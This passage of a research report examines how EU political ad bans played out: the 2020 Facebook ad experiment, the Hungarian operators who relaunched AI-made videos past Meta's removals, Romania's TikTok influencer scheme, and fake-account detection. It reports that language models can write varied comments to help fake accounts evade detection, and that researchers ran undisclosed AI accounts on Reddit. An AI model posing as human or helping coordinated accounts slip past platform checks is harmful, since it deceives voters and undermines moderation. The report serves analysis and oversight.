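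Removing an ad prevents persuasion only if the ad would have persuaded someone. Allcott and colleagues tested whether political ads persuaded people before the 2020 US presidential election, with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the last six weeks of the campaign, Meta replaced all political ads with other ads in the feeds of some randomly chosen participants. For another group on Facebook, it removed only "list-targeted" ads, which advertisers had aimed with their own data, such as contact lists or records of website visitors. A control group saw the usual ads.

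The participants knew that their feeds might change, but not that the study was about ads. They answered surveys in September and again after the vote, and the researchers checked turnout and donations against official records. Meta employees worked on the research, but the academics made the final decisions about the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

Participants in the Facebook control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Half saw about nine or fewer, while the top 1% saw at least 175.

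Removing the ads had no detectable effect on what people knew about politics, how polarized they were, whether they considered the election legitimate, whether they voted or for whom. The results were precise enough to rule out an effect on views of Donald Trump larger than 0.024 standard deviations. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation with a chatbot moved attitudes to basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, fifteen times that limit. But people's views of a sitting president are probably much harder to change than their views of a policy they seldom think about.

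In one exception, people who lost only the list-targeted ads voted for Trump slightly more often than the control group. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. They think it was a fluke, because removing all political ads had no such effect.

The ads' purpose and audience help explain why they had so little effect. Among the presidential ads that the control group saw on Facebook, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw their own party's ads. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had already made up their minds.

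The ads may still have been valuable to the campaigns. Because people mostly saw ads from their own side, the researchers could estimate a party's return on each additional $1,000 it spent on Facebook advertising.

| Outcome per $1,000 | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Net votes for the party's candidate | 14 | −1 to 30 |
| Additional people voting | −7 | −23 to 9 |
| Donations | $687 | −$833 to $2,208 |

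All three intervals include zero, so the ads may have had no effect. But the top of the first interval is 30 votes per $1,000, five times the roughly six votes that an earlier study estimated for television ads. At that rate, a net vote would cost about $33, less than half of the $74 that Chen and colleagues first estimated for persuading a voter with a chatbot. The units differ, though, because a voter who switches candidates counts as two net votes.

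Allcott and colleagues conclude that the ads had little or no effect on the overall outcome, but that even a very small effect could have made them worth buying. The typical supporter saw only about $1.39 worth of extra ads from their own side in six weeks.

The experiment provides little evidence about ads made with AI. It took place before campaigns had today's tools for writing text and making video, and none of the ads could hold a conversation. It also could not have detected a moderate improvement in the ads. Suppose the 2020 ads won 10 net votes per $1,000 and a model could have doubled that to 20. Both figures lie well inside the interval, so the study could not have told them apart.

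The researchers warn that ads may work better earlier in a campaign, or in elections where voters know less about the candidates. They list a study of Facebook ads in Mexican local elections that estimated an effect of 23 votes per thousand showings. That is about 65 times their own estimate, but the Mexican estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The experiment also left out part of what a ban does. Only the participants stopped seeing the ads, so campaigns kept buying them as before. When a platform bans the ads for everyone, campaigns can spend the money on something else.

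### Who gained and who lost

Who Targets Me argues that the bans helped Europe's far right because it had bought few ads. Before the 2025 German election, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) accounted for 2.75% of political ad spending on the major platforms, or roughly €385,000. The Greens spent around ten times as much, and the centre-right CDU and centre-left SPD each spent about five times as much.

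The measured figures show which parties lost the most advertising, but the rest of the argument is inference. The reasoning is that parties without ads depend more on unpaid posts, and that this shifted the balance towards the AfD because it is good at writing the emotional posts that the platforms' algorithms favour. Who Targets Me says that online ads did not decide the vote in Saxony-Anhalt but that their disappearance "probably helped shape the result". It has no estimate of how the parties would have done with the ads.

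The American experiment also gives reason to doubt the argument. If six weeks of ads had no detectable effect on votes, the centrist parties cannot have lost many votes by giving up ads. The argument could still be right if ads work better in Germany than they did in the United States in 2020, or if the AfD gained mainly because of how its opponents changed their campaigns.

Spending patterns elsewhere partly support the claim. In eight of the ten EU countries AlgoSoc studied, centre-left and centre-right parties accounted for at least half of the political ad spending on Meta, and in Germany and Denmark they accounted for 70% or more. Parties that spent a larger share also won a larger share of the vote. The author does not think the ads caused this, since large parties have more to spend.

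Hungary is an exception. Its biggest buyer of political ads was Fidesz, a right-wing populist party that spent more on Google and Meta ads in the 2024 European elections than any other party in the EU. The bans removed far more advertising from the government's side than from the opposition's. Whether a ban favours the far right therefore depends on who bought ads before it and who still buys them afterwards.

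A researcher writing for AlgoSoc, who has analysed targeting in more than 113 elections, expects the bans to hurt small parties and local candidates too. Targeted ads let a pensioners' party look for pensioners, and they let a mayoral candidate reach only the city where she is standing.

German campaigners confirmed part of this when netzpolitik.org asked them about the state elections of September 2026. In *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (Dachwitz, 2026), many say they miss being able to target ads by region, which had let candidates address their own constituencies. Some had also used ads to reach people outside their usual following.

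Most parties had found other ways to campaign. The CDU in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern moved money into better content, its own digital infrastructure, offline campaigning and ads in regional media. The Left in Saxony-Anhalt spent much more on events. The Greens in Berlin handed out stickers that did not look like party material, hoping to interest people beyond their usual voters. Martin Fuchs, a consultant who has followed German online campaigning for more than a decade, said that parties had returned to cinema ads and that Saxony-Anhalt had 40,000 more posters than at the previous election. New parties explained only part of that increase.

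A November 2025 AlgoSoc piece called a large shift to street campaigning unlikely, because it takes volunteers and effort that online ads do not. The German accounts suggest this was too pessimistic, at least for established parties. But they come from only six party campaigns, which had some reason to present themselves as resourceful. Netzpolitik.org did not question the AfD, the party that supposedly gained the most, because it does not want to give far-right parties a platform.

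The bans also made parties more dependent on the platforms' algorithms. Campaigners told Dachwitz that they now make more memes and copy popular formats, such as outfit videos, to get their posts seen. He argues in his commentary that this helps the AfD, both because its provocations spread when supporters cheer them and critics answer them, and because other parties have a reason to imitate its style.

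Dachwitz's example of the imitation is a dispute in Berlin over a swimming afternoon planned for children of colour. Far-right accounts turned it into a scandal, and the CDU then took up the criticism and reached a large audience. Dachwitz expects the AfD to benefit in the end because it had set the agenda. That is plausible, but one dispute is not enough to show that the ad ban caused the imitation, since parties were using outrage to get attention online long before 2025.

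AI-made material can also spread without ads. An AlgoSoc article describes a Dutch Facebook page that used AI to produce racist images and attacks on politicians. It attracted more engagement than any national politician's page before journalists revealed that two far-right members of parliament were running it. An ad ban would not have stopped the page, because Meta still lets people post about politics for free. Meta had stopped selling political ads only weeks before the Dutch election, so the example does not show that the ban helped the page.

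### The duty to enforce a ban

The TTPA does not require a platform to sell political ads, but a platform that refuses them still has responsibilities under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission's election guidelines of April 2024 advise very large platforms that ban political ads to have "efficient verification systems" and to enforce the ban. The guidelines also recommend that platforms measure how well their protections work during each election.

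The guidelines are not law, but a platform that chooses another method must prove to the Commission that its method is equally effective, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) explains. If the Commission has doubts, it can demand information or open formal proceedings.

Meta would have trouble meeting that standard with its record in Cyprus. It is up to the Commission to decide whether this breaches the DSA.

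The Commission is revising the guidelines. In March 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron called for an urgent update with stricter controls on algorithms (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026, *Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance*). The Commission published a draft on November 10, 2026, and took comments until November 23.

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* lists five main changes. Several address the unpaid posts that campaigns now rely on more, and none is about enforcing bans on political ads. Under the draft, platforms should test their recommendation algorithms for manipulation before every national election and keep a record of changes to them in the six months before a vote. They should also detect networks of fake accounts early, label deepfakes clearly, keep the labels on when people share them, and quickly remove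 illegal deepfakes of candidates. The draft also includes better protection of candidates against threats and impersonation.

The 2024 guidelines already ask platforms to review their measures after an election and publish a version of the review. The draft's remaining change is to ask them to report to the Commission and national authorities within 30 days of the election. Had that deadline applied to the Cypriot election of May 24, 2026, Meta's report would have been due by June 23.

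## How advertisers got around the bans in Hungary

Hungary elected a new parliament on April 12, 2026, six months after Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU. Fidesz, the ruling party, had relied heavily on such ads. Early in 2026 it trailed the opposition party TISZA by more than ten percentage points in the polls, so it had a strong reason to keep advertising.

### Candidates on their own pages

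Some Fidesz candidates submitted political ads as if they were ordinary ones. According to a count by Political Capital that Lakmusz reported, 14 of the party's 106 constituency candidates placed 181 ads on Facebook between January 1 and 25. Meta classified 19 of the ads as political and took them down after they had gone live, but it did not remove the other 162.

Lakmusz compared the ads Meta removed with those it allowed and could see no difference. On January 20, one candidate advertised a poll that predicted a Fidesz victory, and Meta removed the ad. Six days later she advertised the results of another survey, and that ad ran. Meta allowed a second candidate, who also heads the national chamber of agriculture, to advertise a salt cave, but removed his video about the chamber's work with an animal protection foundation.

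The ads that still ran after the bans avoided explicit party branding, according to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban*. They promoted surveys, local events, government measures or the candidate's image. The EU definition of political advertising still generally covers such ads because they come from candidates.

Meta's policy may have been less clear in Hungary. The English version covers any ad by, on behalf of or about a candidate. Liberties points out that the Hungarian version could be read as covering such ads only if they try to influence the election. The difference may be a translation error, but Meta's decisions in Hungary were closer to the narrower reading. Many candidates had verified their identity with Meta before the ban, so Meta could have blocked their pages from advertising without examining each ad.

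The 10% removal rate applies only to January, because Meta kept reviewing ads from Fidesz-linked pages and labelled many more of them as political in February.

Meta classified an even smaller share of ads as political when the pages running them did not belong to a candidate. Bence Tuzson, the justice minister, was running for re-election in the fifth constituency of Pest County, just outside Budapest. Three new Facebook pages that looked like lifestyle, infotainment or regional news outlets promoted short videos featuring him. The pages ran 1,257 ads between October 9, 2025 and January 26, 2026, and Meta classified 45 of them, or 4%, as political.

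Liberties found only one documented case on TikTok in the months before the official campaign. A Fidesz candidate appeared in a paid campaign video on the account of a civil association she had founded. TikTok's restrictions did not stop the ad, which reached more than 200,000 users.

Almost all of this advertising came from Fidesz. Political Capital checked the pages of 407 politicians and organizations linked to Fidesz, TISZA and a smaller opposition party, the Democratic Coalition (DK). Of the 457 ads those pages launched between January 1 and February 11, Fidesz pages placed 456 and DK placed one. A poorly enforced ban therefore favoured the party that ignored it.

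### Political ads under other headings

Google's archive listed political ads under unrelated topics. Hunyadi and colleagues found two government ads with the same text, "The West's puppets want to raise taxes", one filed under "Beauty and Personal Care" and the other under "Arts and Entertainment". They attribute these labels to Google's own classification, so the labels are evidence that the filter was poor, not that the buyer chose a false category.

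The ads promoted the "National Consultation", a questionnaire that the government sends to every household. Street billboards in the same campaign showed Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The version on Meta left out her face, and Hunyadi and colleagues think the government did this to get the ad past Meta's filter.

Fidesz also used ads to recruit online supporters. It had set up an online activist group called "Fight Club" and a network of Facebook groups called "Digital Civic Circles", whose members help to spread the party's posts. By mid-February 2026 the two had run more than 4,000 ads on Meta inviting people to join or interact with them, according to Krekó and Molnár's *The Houdini Ads* (2026), an update by two of Hunyadi's co-authors. Hunyadi and colleagues examined recruitment ads of this kind in 2025 and found that neither Meta nor Google had classified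 them as political.

A recruitment ad may contain no political argument, but the party can later send new members political messages without buying another ad. But according to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026), the two networks increased the reach of Fidesz's content only to a limited extent, and paid ads had reached far more people.

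### A proxy group and a false profile

The National Resistance Movement (NEM, its Hungarian initials), which Hunyadi and colleagues describe as government-organized, specialized in AI-made video. In one cartoon, a fox warns the animals living beside the river Tisza about a property tax. The river shares its name with the opposition party TISZA, which Fidesz was accusing of planning new taxes. Another video showed the party's leader, Péter Magyar, raving in a straitjacket. Both ran as ads on Facebook.

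The table shows how NEM's advertising grew after the ban. The first row comes from Hunyadi and colleagues, the second from Krekó and Molnár and the last from a later brief by Liberties.

| Counted up to | Ads since the ban | Labelled political by Meta | Minimum spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 4, 2025 | 76 | 62% | €64,300 |
| February 15, 2026 | 94 | 95% | €148,360 |
| Late March 2026 | 183 | 84% | About €200,000 |

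Meta eventually recognized most of these ads, but often too late. Of the 47 it had removed by December, ten had run for less than an hour and 18 for at least a week. NEM advertised one video in 30 versions that differed only in their target audience. Meta labelled 21 of them political and did not label the other nine.

By mid-February, NEM's four most popular videos had 28, 17, 10 and 10 million views. Comparable videos that NEM did not advertise had between 14,000 and 57,000. Most of the audience came from paid delivery. NEM may have chosen its best videos to advertise, and one person can watch a video many times, but these are unlikely to explain a more than 170-fold gap.

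NEM also reached that audience cheaply, at about €2.30 per thousand views (€148,360 divided by the 65 million views of the top four videos). The true price may have been higher, because the spending figure is a minimum and many of the views may have been very short. Even so, there is no sign that the ban made it expensive for NEM to reach people.

Late in the campaign, an individual profile also began running pro-government ads. It was created on March 30, 2026, under a false name and with a photo of a Russian businessman. Liberties reports that within days the profile had launched at least 34 ads for about €5,000, and that at least 6.8 million users had seen them. Facebook has only about 7.1 million monthly users in Hungary, according to the country's media authority, the NMHH, so the 6.8 million probably counts some people more than once.

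Foreign operators bought ads too. *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), which draws on Lakmusz's work for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), describes fake news articles that researchers linked to the Russian group Storm-1516. Facebook ads for two of the articles reached around 100,000 users, but the articles did not spread to mainstream media.

### Four anonymous pages in one constituency

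The best-documented operation took place in Tuzson's constituency, which has about 76,000 registered voters in five municipalities. Voltsichina and colleagues, who work for Political Capital and the civil society group Alliance4Europe, collected all 662 ads run by four Facebook pages that advertised AI-made videos there.

| Page (in English) | Ads | Active in 2026 | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not Our War | 379 | January 16 – March 7 | Realistic scenes of the horrors of war |
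| Not Our Way | 112 | February 27 – April 7 | Similar war scenes, including several of the same videos |
| Dog Adventures | 121 | February 20 – April 10 | Cartoons for the Two-Tailed Dog Party's candidate and against TISZA's |
| For a Clean Future! | 50 | February 18 – April 9 | Realistic fakes of the DK and TISZA candidates |

The two war pages named no party, but their message was close to Fidesz's claim that a change of government would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. The other two pages posed as supporters of two small opposition parties and attacked the TISZA candidate. Both small parties denied any connection with the pages. The candidate with the most votes wins the seat, so an opposition voter who switched from TISZA to a small party would help Fidesz.

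The Facebook page Not Our War had only 338 followers on February 20, when Lakmusz published an investigation of it, available in English as EDMO's *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads*. People had already played the page's videos 793,500 times. It had run 132 ads, 93 aimed at the constituency and the rest at the whole country. Meta had removed 18 of them for violent content, but none for being political.

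Meta eventually removed 1 of the 70 ads the page launched in January, 175 of the 233 it launched in February, and 65 of the 76 it launched in March. Compared with the February 20 count, these totals show that about 170 of the February ads started in the last eight days of the month, and that Meta made about nine in ten of its removals of February ads after February 20. Meta may have reacted to the volume of ads, the press coverage or the start of the official campaign on February 21, but the data do not show which.

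Dog Adventures published only ads. It ran 121 ads for five videos and had at least one active on each of the 50 days from February 20 to April 10. Meta classified all 121 as political. Yet of the 116 ads that followed the first ad for a video, 111 (96%) started on the day an earlier ad ended or the day after.

The 96% measures how continuous the advertising was. It does not show that the operators replaced 111 removed ads one by one, because they launched ads in batches and some ads may have ended as planned. For example, they launched the 37 ads for one video on eight separate days, up to ten at a time. Each ad ran for one to three days, with up to 17 running at once. When Meta stopped some, others usually kept the video in circulation until the next batch.

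### Why removals did not stop the campaign

Meta's system appears to have treated each ad as a separate case. Removing an ad had no visible effect on the next ad with the same video, on the page that ran it, or on other pages aimed at the same towns.

One war video, about a couple with "Mr." and "Mrs." mugs, shows what this meant in practice:

1. On January 31, Not Our War launched nine test ads for the video, and Meta stopped none of them.
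2. On February 24 the page launched ten more. Meta removed all ten as political by February 28.
3. On February 28 an ad for the same video appeared on Not Our Way, a page created the day before. It ran until March 24 and reached 76,831 accounts.
4. On March 19 Not Our Way added five ads, one for each municipality. Meta stopped these and the earlier ad on March 23 and 24.
5. On March 26 the page launched five more, which lasted three days.

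The removals on March 23 and 24 suggest that Meta eventually linked the ads on Not Our Way to one another. But nothing suggests that it linked that page to Not Our War, although both pages ran the same video and targeted the same area.

Meta was also inconsistent about another video, which shows a soldier dying and leaving behind his partner and their baby. The video ran for two weeks in January without a response from Meta. On February 6, Not Our War launched ten ads for it with the same settings. Meta removed five for violence within four days and left the other five running until February 23. Later in February, Meta began removing the video as political. The operators had meanwhile released a version with a less violent opening, but they went back to the original once Meta was no longer removing it for violence.

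Advertisers also lose little money when an ad is removed. Meta charges for ads as it delivers them, so an ad that it stops after two days has already reached the people the advertiser paid to reach. Voltsichina and colleagues call enforcement a "running cost rather than a barrier". Suspending the page or the person paying would hurt the operator more, especially if opening a new account required a new verified identity.

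Linking ads to one another would have stopped many of the relaunches. If Meta had blocked each Dog Adventures video after first recognizing it as political, most of the 121 ads would probably never have run. But the page's most widely seen ad, which reached 158,687 accounts, was one of only eight for its first video. A system that acts only on repeats still lets the first ad through, so Meta would also have needed to review ads from new pages more carefully before they ran.

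Outsiders cannot see Meta's internal systems, so Meta may have had tools for linking ads but not used them, or the tools may have failed. Meta can act against whole pages. When Lakmusz reported three other pages for publishing unlabelled AI videos of politicians, Meta removed two and did nothing about the third. Repeat offenders could also escape consequences outside Hungary, even when they were not anonymous. Carolan reports that a Cypriot candidate kept advertising after 19 violations.

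Judging ads by their content also blocked legitimate advertisers. Faktograf, a Croatian fact-checking site, told SEE Check that Meta initially approved none of the site's ads after the ban. Meta later approved most of the site's ads on Croatian and European politics, but rejected every ad for articles about Donald Trump's threats toward Greenland.

### What happened to reported items

Political Capital and Lakmusz reported suspicious material to the platforms through the EU's Rapid Response System, which monitors also used in Cyprus. The table shows what share of this material the platforms removed.

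| Platform | Reported by | Items | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Political Capital | 1,739 items of all kinds | 73% (61% of the ads) |
| Meta | Lakmusz | 86 links | 77% |
| Google | Political Capital | 15 ads | None |
| TikTok | Political Capital | 105 accounts | None |

These rates measure how platforms respond to reports, not how much they find without them. Meta usually responded in less than a day, and within one or two hours on election day, but not at weekends. That is fast for ordinary content moderation, but even a one-day delay could cover much of the time that a Dog Adventures ad ran if it lasted between one and three days.

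Google's zero rests on very little evidence, so it may not mean that Google did worse than Meta, which scored 73%. All 15 ads promoted the same government petition, so Google may have made essentially one decision 15 times. Political Capital said the ads were substantially identical to ones Meta had removed, which suggests Google could have recognized them as political. Google also never replied to the emails.

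The TikTok figure concerns coordination between accounts rather than political ads. A Romanian group had identified the 105 accounts as a coordinated network, and TikTok replied that it had found no current violations. Coordination is harder to judge than whether an ad is political, so TikTok may have been right. The researchers could not tell because TikTok did not explain how it had checked.

The NMHH wrote after the election that it had received no indication of an incident or a systemic risk to the vote. This is weak evidence that there was none, because monitors had little reason to report ads to the NMHH. It cannot order the removal of online content or supervise Meta, which is based in Ireland. When it received emails about an AI video in which Fidesz's Budapest branch showed a Hungarian soldier being executed, it replied that it had no authority to act.

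### What the ads achieved

The reach figures show that the four pages could find a large audience, but not how many voters saw the ads. One Dog Adventures ad reached 158,687 accounts, more than twice the number of registered voters in the constituency, so more than half of those accounts were duplicates or belonged to people who could not vote there. Meta also infers where people live, so an ad aimed at a town may reach people registered somewhere else.

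Nobody has identified the operators, and Voltsichina and colleagues do not claim that the four pages had a common origin. Lakmusz noticed that the president of Fidesz's youth organization and a Fidesz county politician followed Not Our War, but people can follow a page without helping to run it. The attempt to split the opposition vote is also an inference, though the choice of constituency and candidates makes it a reasonable one.

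If that was the aim, it failed, because Tuzson, who had won the seat with 46% in 2022, lost to the TISZA candidate. The Two-Tailed Dog Party won less than 1% of the vote. If its share in this constituency was similar, Dog Adventures persuaded at most about one voter in a hundred to vote for the party. The ads could still have discouraged some TISZA supporters from voting, but no study has measured this.

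Fidesz lost the national election as well, with 36% of the vote. Political Capital thinks this share suggests the party's campaign had a significant impact, but a party that had governed for sixteen years would have kept many supporters even with a weak campaign.

Liberties concludes that the bans moved paid influence into less transparent forms without reducing attempts to influence voters. But according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), journalists at Lakmusz argue that the bans did more good than harm because they severely disrupted Fidesz's propaganda.

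The spending figures partly support Lakmusz's journalists. In the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz and its allies spent €9.2 million on Meta and Google ads, or about €1 million a month. NEM's known spending after the ban averages about €36,000 a month. That excludes every other advertiser and all the ads Meta never labelled, so the real total was certainly higher. But even ten times that amount would be about a third of the earlier rate. The bans probably reduced exposure to paid political ads considerably, while hiding much of the remaining advertising from public view.

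### What AI added

Cheap AI video made it possible to produce war dramas for a single constituency. By February 20, Not Our War had published 12 different short films with soldiers, funerals and grieving families. Filming such scenes with actors would have been hard to justify for 76,000 voters. For a Clean Future! also used AI to put two real candidates into scenes that never happened.

Political Capital suspects that AI-made videos also pass through the platforms' filters more easily, but the figures do not clearly support this. By mid-February, Meta had labelled 95% of NEM's ads for AI videos as political, compared with 71% of the ads from Fidesz-linked pages. The comparison is rough because Meta had more time to review NEM's ads, some of which dated from October. But Tuzson's supporters got 96% of their ads past Meta with short videos of the minister himself.

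According to EDMO, most of the AI videos were easy to recognize as artificial and had relatively low potential to deceive people. Fidesz's campaign director posted one of the exceptions, a realistic video in which Magyar appeared to say things about pensions that he had never said.

Krekó, Demény and colleagues report in *Hungary's 2026 Election* on a telephone survey of 1,000 adults from late March. In the survey, 73% had seen AI-generated content on social media, 37% had at some point believed manipulated content was real, and 90% called the use of such content in politics entirely unacceptable.

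Krekó and colleagues think this disapproval helps explain why the videos did not save Fidesz. The survey cannot establish that, because people may disapprove of a method and still be influenced by it. Their other explanations include a more trusted challenger, voters' fatigue with government disinformation and early warnings about manipulation.

Evading the bans took very little AI. The operators mostly resubmitted the same videos, and Voltsichina and colleagues conclude that the methods "required little more than persistence". The Hungarian case is therefore stronger evidence of weak enforcement than of any new power that AI gives campaigns.

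If Meta blocked every copy of a removed video, AI might matter more, because an operator could use it to make a new video each time and matching identical files would no longer be enough. Meta would then have to rely on links between pages, audiences and the people paying. Safeguards in video models would cover only part of the problem, since they could block a lifelike fake of a real candidate but would probably still allow a video of an invented widow crying at a grave.

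### Ireland and Malta

The Irish Times found that Meta also relied on outside reports in Ireland, where it rejected politicians' ads when someone alerted it. Platforms did worse with unpaid posts. The Irish Times' *Online platforms did not remove disinformation posts during 2025 presidential election* (2026) reports that researchers flagged 85 items as electoral disinformation and that platforms acted on only 13. This 15% is not directly comparable with Meta's removal rates in Hungary, because deciding whether a post is disinformation is harder than recognizing a politician's ad.

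MedDMO's *Malta general election 2026* (2026) describes political ads that broke the platforms' own rules as prevalent, and reports more AI-made propaganda. MedDMO separately studied a suspected coordinated operation that used AI content, according to BusinessNow.mt's *Suspected influence operation ran prior to general election, study finds*. Around the time the prime minister called the election, someone registered several new web domains for sites that favoured the governing Labour Party. Political ads got past the bans in both Ireland and Malta, but neither case provides evidence of the rapid relaunching or replacement pages seen in Hungary.

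## Influencers, automated accounts and phone calls

Even if Meta had caught every undeclared ad in Hungary, Fidesz could still have run fake accounts, telephoned voters or paid popular creators to praise it. None of these methods uses the platform's ad system, so ad review, targeting limits and ad archives do not apply. Other controls do apply, but they depend on detecting a fake user, a false phone number or a hidden payment.

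### How paid posts escape the ad system

A party that buys an ad pays the platform, which can review the ad and record the sale. If the party hires an influencer instead, it pays the creator, and the platform receives what looks like an ordinary post, with no order to review and no payment to put in an archive. The platform's recommendation algorithm then delivers the post for free.

The usual control requires creators to label paid posts. TikTok goes further by banning political advertising, which it defines to include paid support for or opposition to a politician. To enforce that ban, it has to find out about payments made outside the platform. Liberties considers covert outreach to small influencers one of the main risks on TikTok during Hungary's campaign, but warns that outsiders can see too little of the platform to judge how common it was.

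The TTPA's definition of political advertising is broad enough to cover paid influencer posts. But the planned EU repository will record ads sold through platforms' own systems, and Liberties points out that influencers, as small enterprises, will not have to submit their posts themselves. Payment in kind is even harder to trace. In December 2025, pro-government influencers travelled with Prime Minister Viktor Orbán to an EU summit and published many posts that matched the government's message.

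Software could help find undisclosed sponsorship, but few researchers have focused on it. *Computational studies in influencer marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that most aimed to improve commercial results, with little attention to whether creators followed the rules.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024, with 22.94% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Less than four weeks earlier, polls had put him below 1%, according to a declassified note from Romania's domestic intelligence service, the SRI (2024). The service attributed his rise to a coordinated campaign on TikTok, and the Constitutional Court annulled the election on December 6.

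One part of that campaign used influencers who mostly did not know whom they were promoting. The French agency that monitors foreign digital interference describes the method in VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025):

1. A client placed an order on FameUp, a Romanian marketplace that connects advertisers with influencers.
2. The influencers received a script about the qualities of an ideal president, with hashtags to use. The script named no candidate.
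3. They posted their videos, which looked like appeals to turn out and vote.
4. Coordinated accounts filled the comments with messages saying that Georgescu was the ideal candidate. This linked his name to popular videos and encouraged TikTok's algorithm to recommend material about him.

According to the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note*, about 130 accounts took part, and most did not mark their videos as paid. The usual rate was about 390 lei (€78) per 20,000 followers. When the influencers learned who had benefited, many deleted their posts, and only 51 still had them online when the ministry wrote its note.

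The client may have been a rival party. The investigative outlet Snoop.ro reported that the centre-right National Liberal Party (PNL) had paid for the campaign through an agency, Kensington Communication (Kroet, 2024, *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*). Kensington denied promoting Georgescu and said someone had altered its order on FameUp, changing the hashtag from "balance and sincerity" to "balance and verticality", according to Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*. FameUp named two other organizations, which VIGINUM could not trace. An ad archive with verified buyers would at least have recorded who placed the order.

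The influencer videos alone cannot explain the result. Kroet reports that they had 2.4 million views in total. If every view had reached a different voter and one in twenty of those voters had switched to Georgescu, he would have gained 120,000 votes, about 6% of the more than two million he received.

The scheme was also not especially cheap. The influencers together had about eight million followers, so one post from each at the going rate would have cost roughly €31,000, or €13 per thousand views. Hungary's National Resistance Movement later paid Meta about €2.30 per thousand for its most popular videos. These are rough figures, but they suggest that a campaign would hire influencers for their credibility or to avoid ad rules rather than to save money.

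Influencers who openly supported Georgescu also received money. One Romanian, Bogdan Peșchir, sent at least $381,000 through TikTok's gift system in the month before the vote. TikTok processed those payments itself, so it could have noticed large gifts from one person to many accounts that backed the same candidate.

### What TikTok found, and when

The SRI said that about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. On December 7, 2024, TikTok told the European Commission, in reply to its questions, that it had seen no evidence of such a network working for Georgescu. *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report by Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, publishes that reply and argues that it weakens the case for annulment.

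TikTok later reported a network of 27,217 fake accounts that used a seller of fake engagement to post comments on a large scale, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). Its similar size does not prove that it was the network the SRI described. VIGINUM notes that these accounts mainly promoted the Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR) party, and Georgescu to a lesser extent. TikTok acted against them only between December 2024 and January 2025, after the vote.

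The timing of the views is also in dispute. According to the interior ministry's note, views surged to hundreds of millions after November 25, and there was no artificial amplification on TikTok up to election day. Views after the vote could not have changed it. According to VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, no one had proved the Russian role that the SRI suggested. The evidence that people manipulated TikTok is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the manipulation decided the election or that Russia directed it.

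On December 17, 2024, the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) says the proceedings cover whether TikTok protected its recommendation system from coordinated or automated manipulation, and its policy on political ads and paid political content, including content from influencers. The DSA is the EU's main delivery control on both influencers and automated accounts because it makes the platform responsible for the risk even when it sold no ad.

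The Commission has been slow to use it. On October 8, 2026, a spokesman said the case was still open and TikTok risked a fine (Hodea, 2026, *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*). The Commission was also using evidence from later elections in other countries. In November, EU regulators accused TikTok of breaking online content rules through its "rabbit hole" effect (Sîrbu, 2026, *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”*), but this was not a finding about the Romanian election.

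Stronger enforcement can also remove legitimate posts. According to the House committee's report, as described by Nuttall (2026) in *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, Romanian regulators at one point asked TikTok to take down "all materials containing Calin Georgescu images". The Commission called the committee's allegations of censorship "pure nonsense". Whatever the merits of the wider dispute, an order that broad would remove news reports and sincere supporters' posts along with the fake ones.

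### Detecting accounts by what they do

Platforms look for fake accounts mainly by examining how accounts behave. Accounts that share a device or an internet address, post the same text or become active at the same moment probably have the same operator. Each sign is weak on its own, because real supporters also repeat slogans and post on the same evening, so platforms have to combine several.

Operators can learn to avoid these signs. According to the SRI, the pro-Georgescu accounts each used a separate internet address. Organizers on Telegram and Discord gave volunteers ready-made videos and told them to edit each one with TikTok's or Instagram's own tools so that the platform would treat it as original. A language model can make text look original too, by writing a different comment for each account. Other signs remain, such as when the accounts were created and which posts they all support.

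Outsiders have less information than the platform, so disagreements like the one over the 105 TikTok accounts reported before Hungary's election are hard to settle. Voltsichina and colleagues list coordinated fake behaviour among the campaign's recurring enforcement gaps, but the 105 accounts may have belonged to enthusiastic supporters.

Accounts that post obviously synthetic videos should be easier to find. EDMO's *The matryoshkas operation has been activated* describes 17 TikTok channels, all launched in March 2026, in which AI-made characters attacked the opposition party TISZA. The channels had reached tens of thousands of people. Researchers began monitoring them on March 17, and six had disappeared by the time the report was published. In *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary’s Orbán*, Lee and Roache (2026) report finding 34 anonymous accounts that had posted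 hundreds of AI videos.

The loss of six out of 17 accounts doesn't show how often TikTok detects AI-run accounts. TikTok may have removed the six because of the researchers' attention, or the operators may have deleted them. The sample also leaves out any accounts that TikTok caught before the researchers saw them, and any that looked human enough to escape notice by both TikTok and the researchers. To measure detection, researchers would have to create AI-run accounts themselves and count how many TikTok caught.

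### The undisclosed accounts on Reddit

A team at the University of Zurich came close to such a test, though it set out to measure persuasion. From November 2024 to March 2025, it ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team did not disclose that its comments were AI-written, although the forum's rules required it to.

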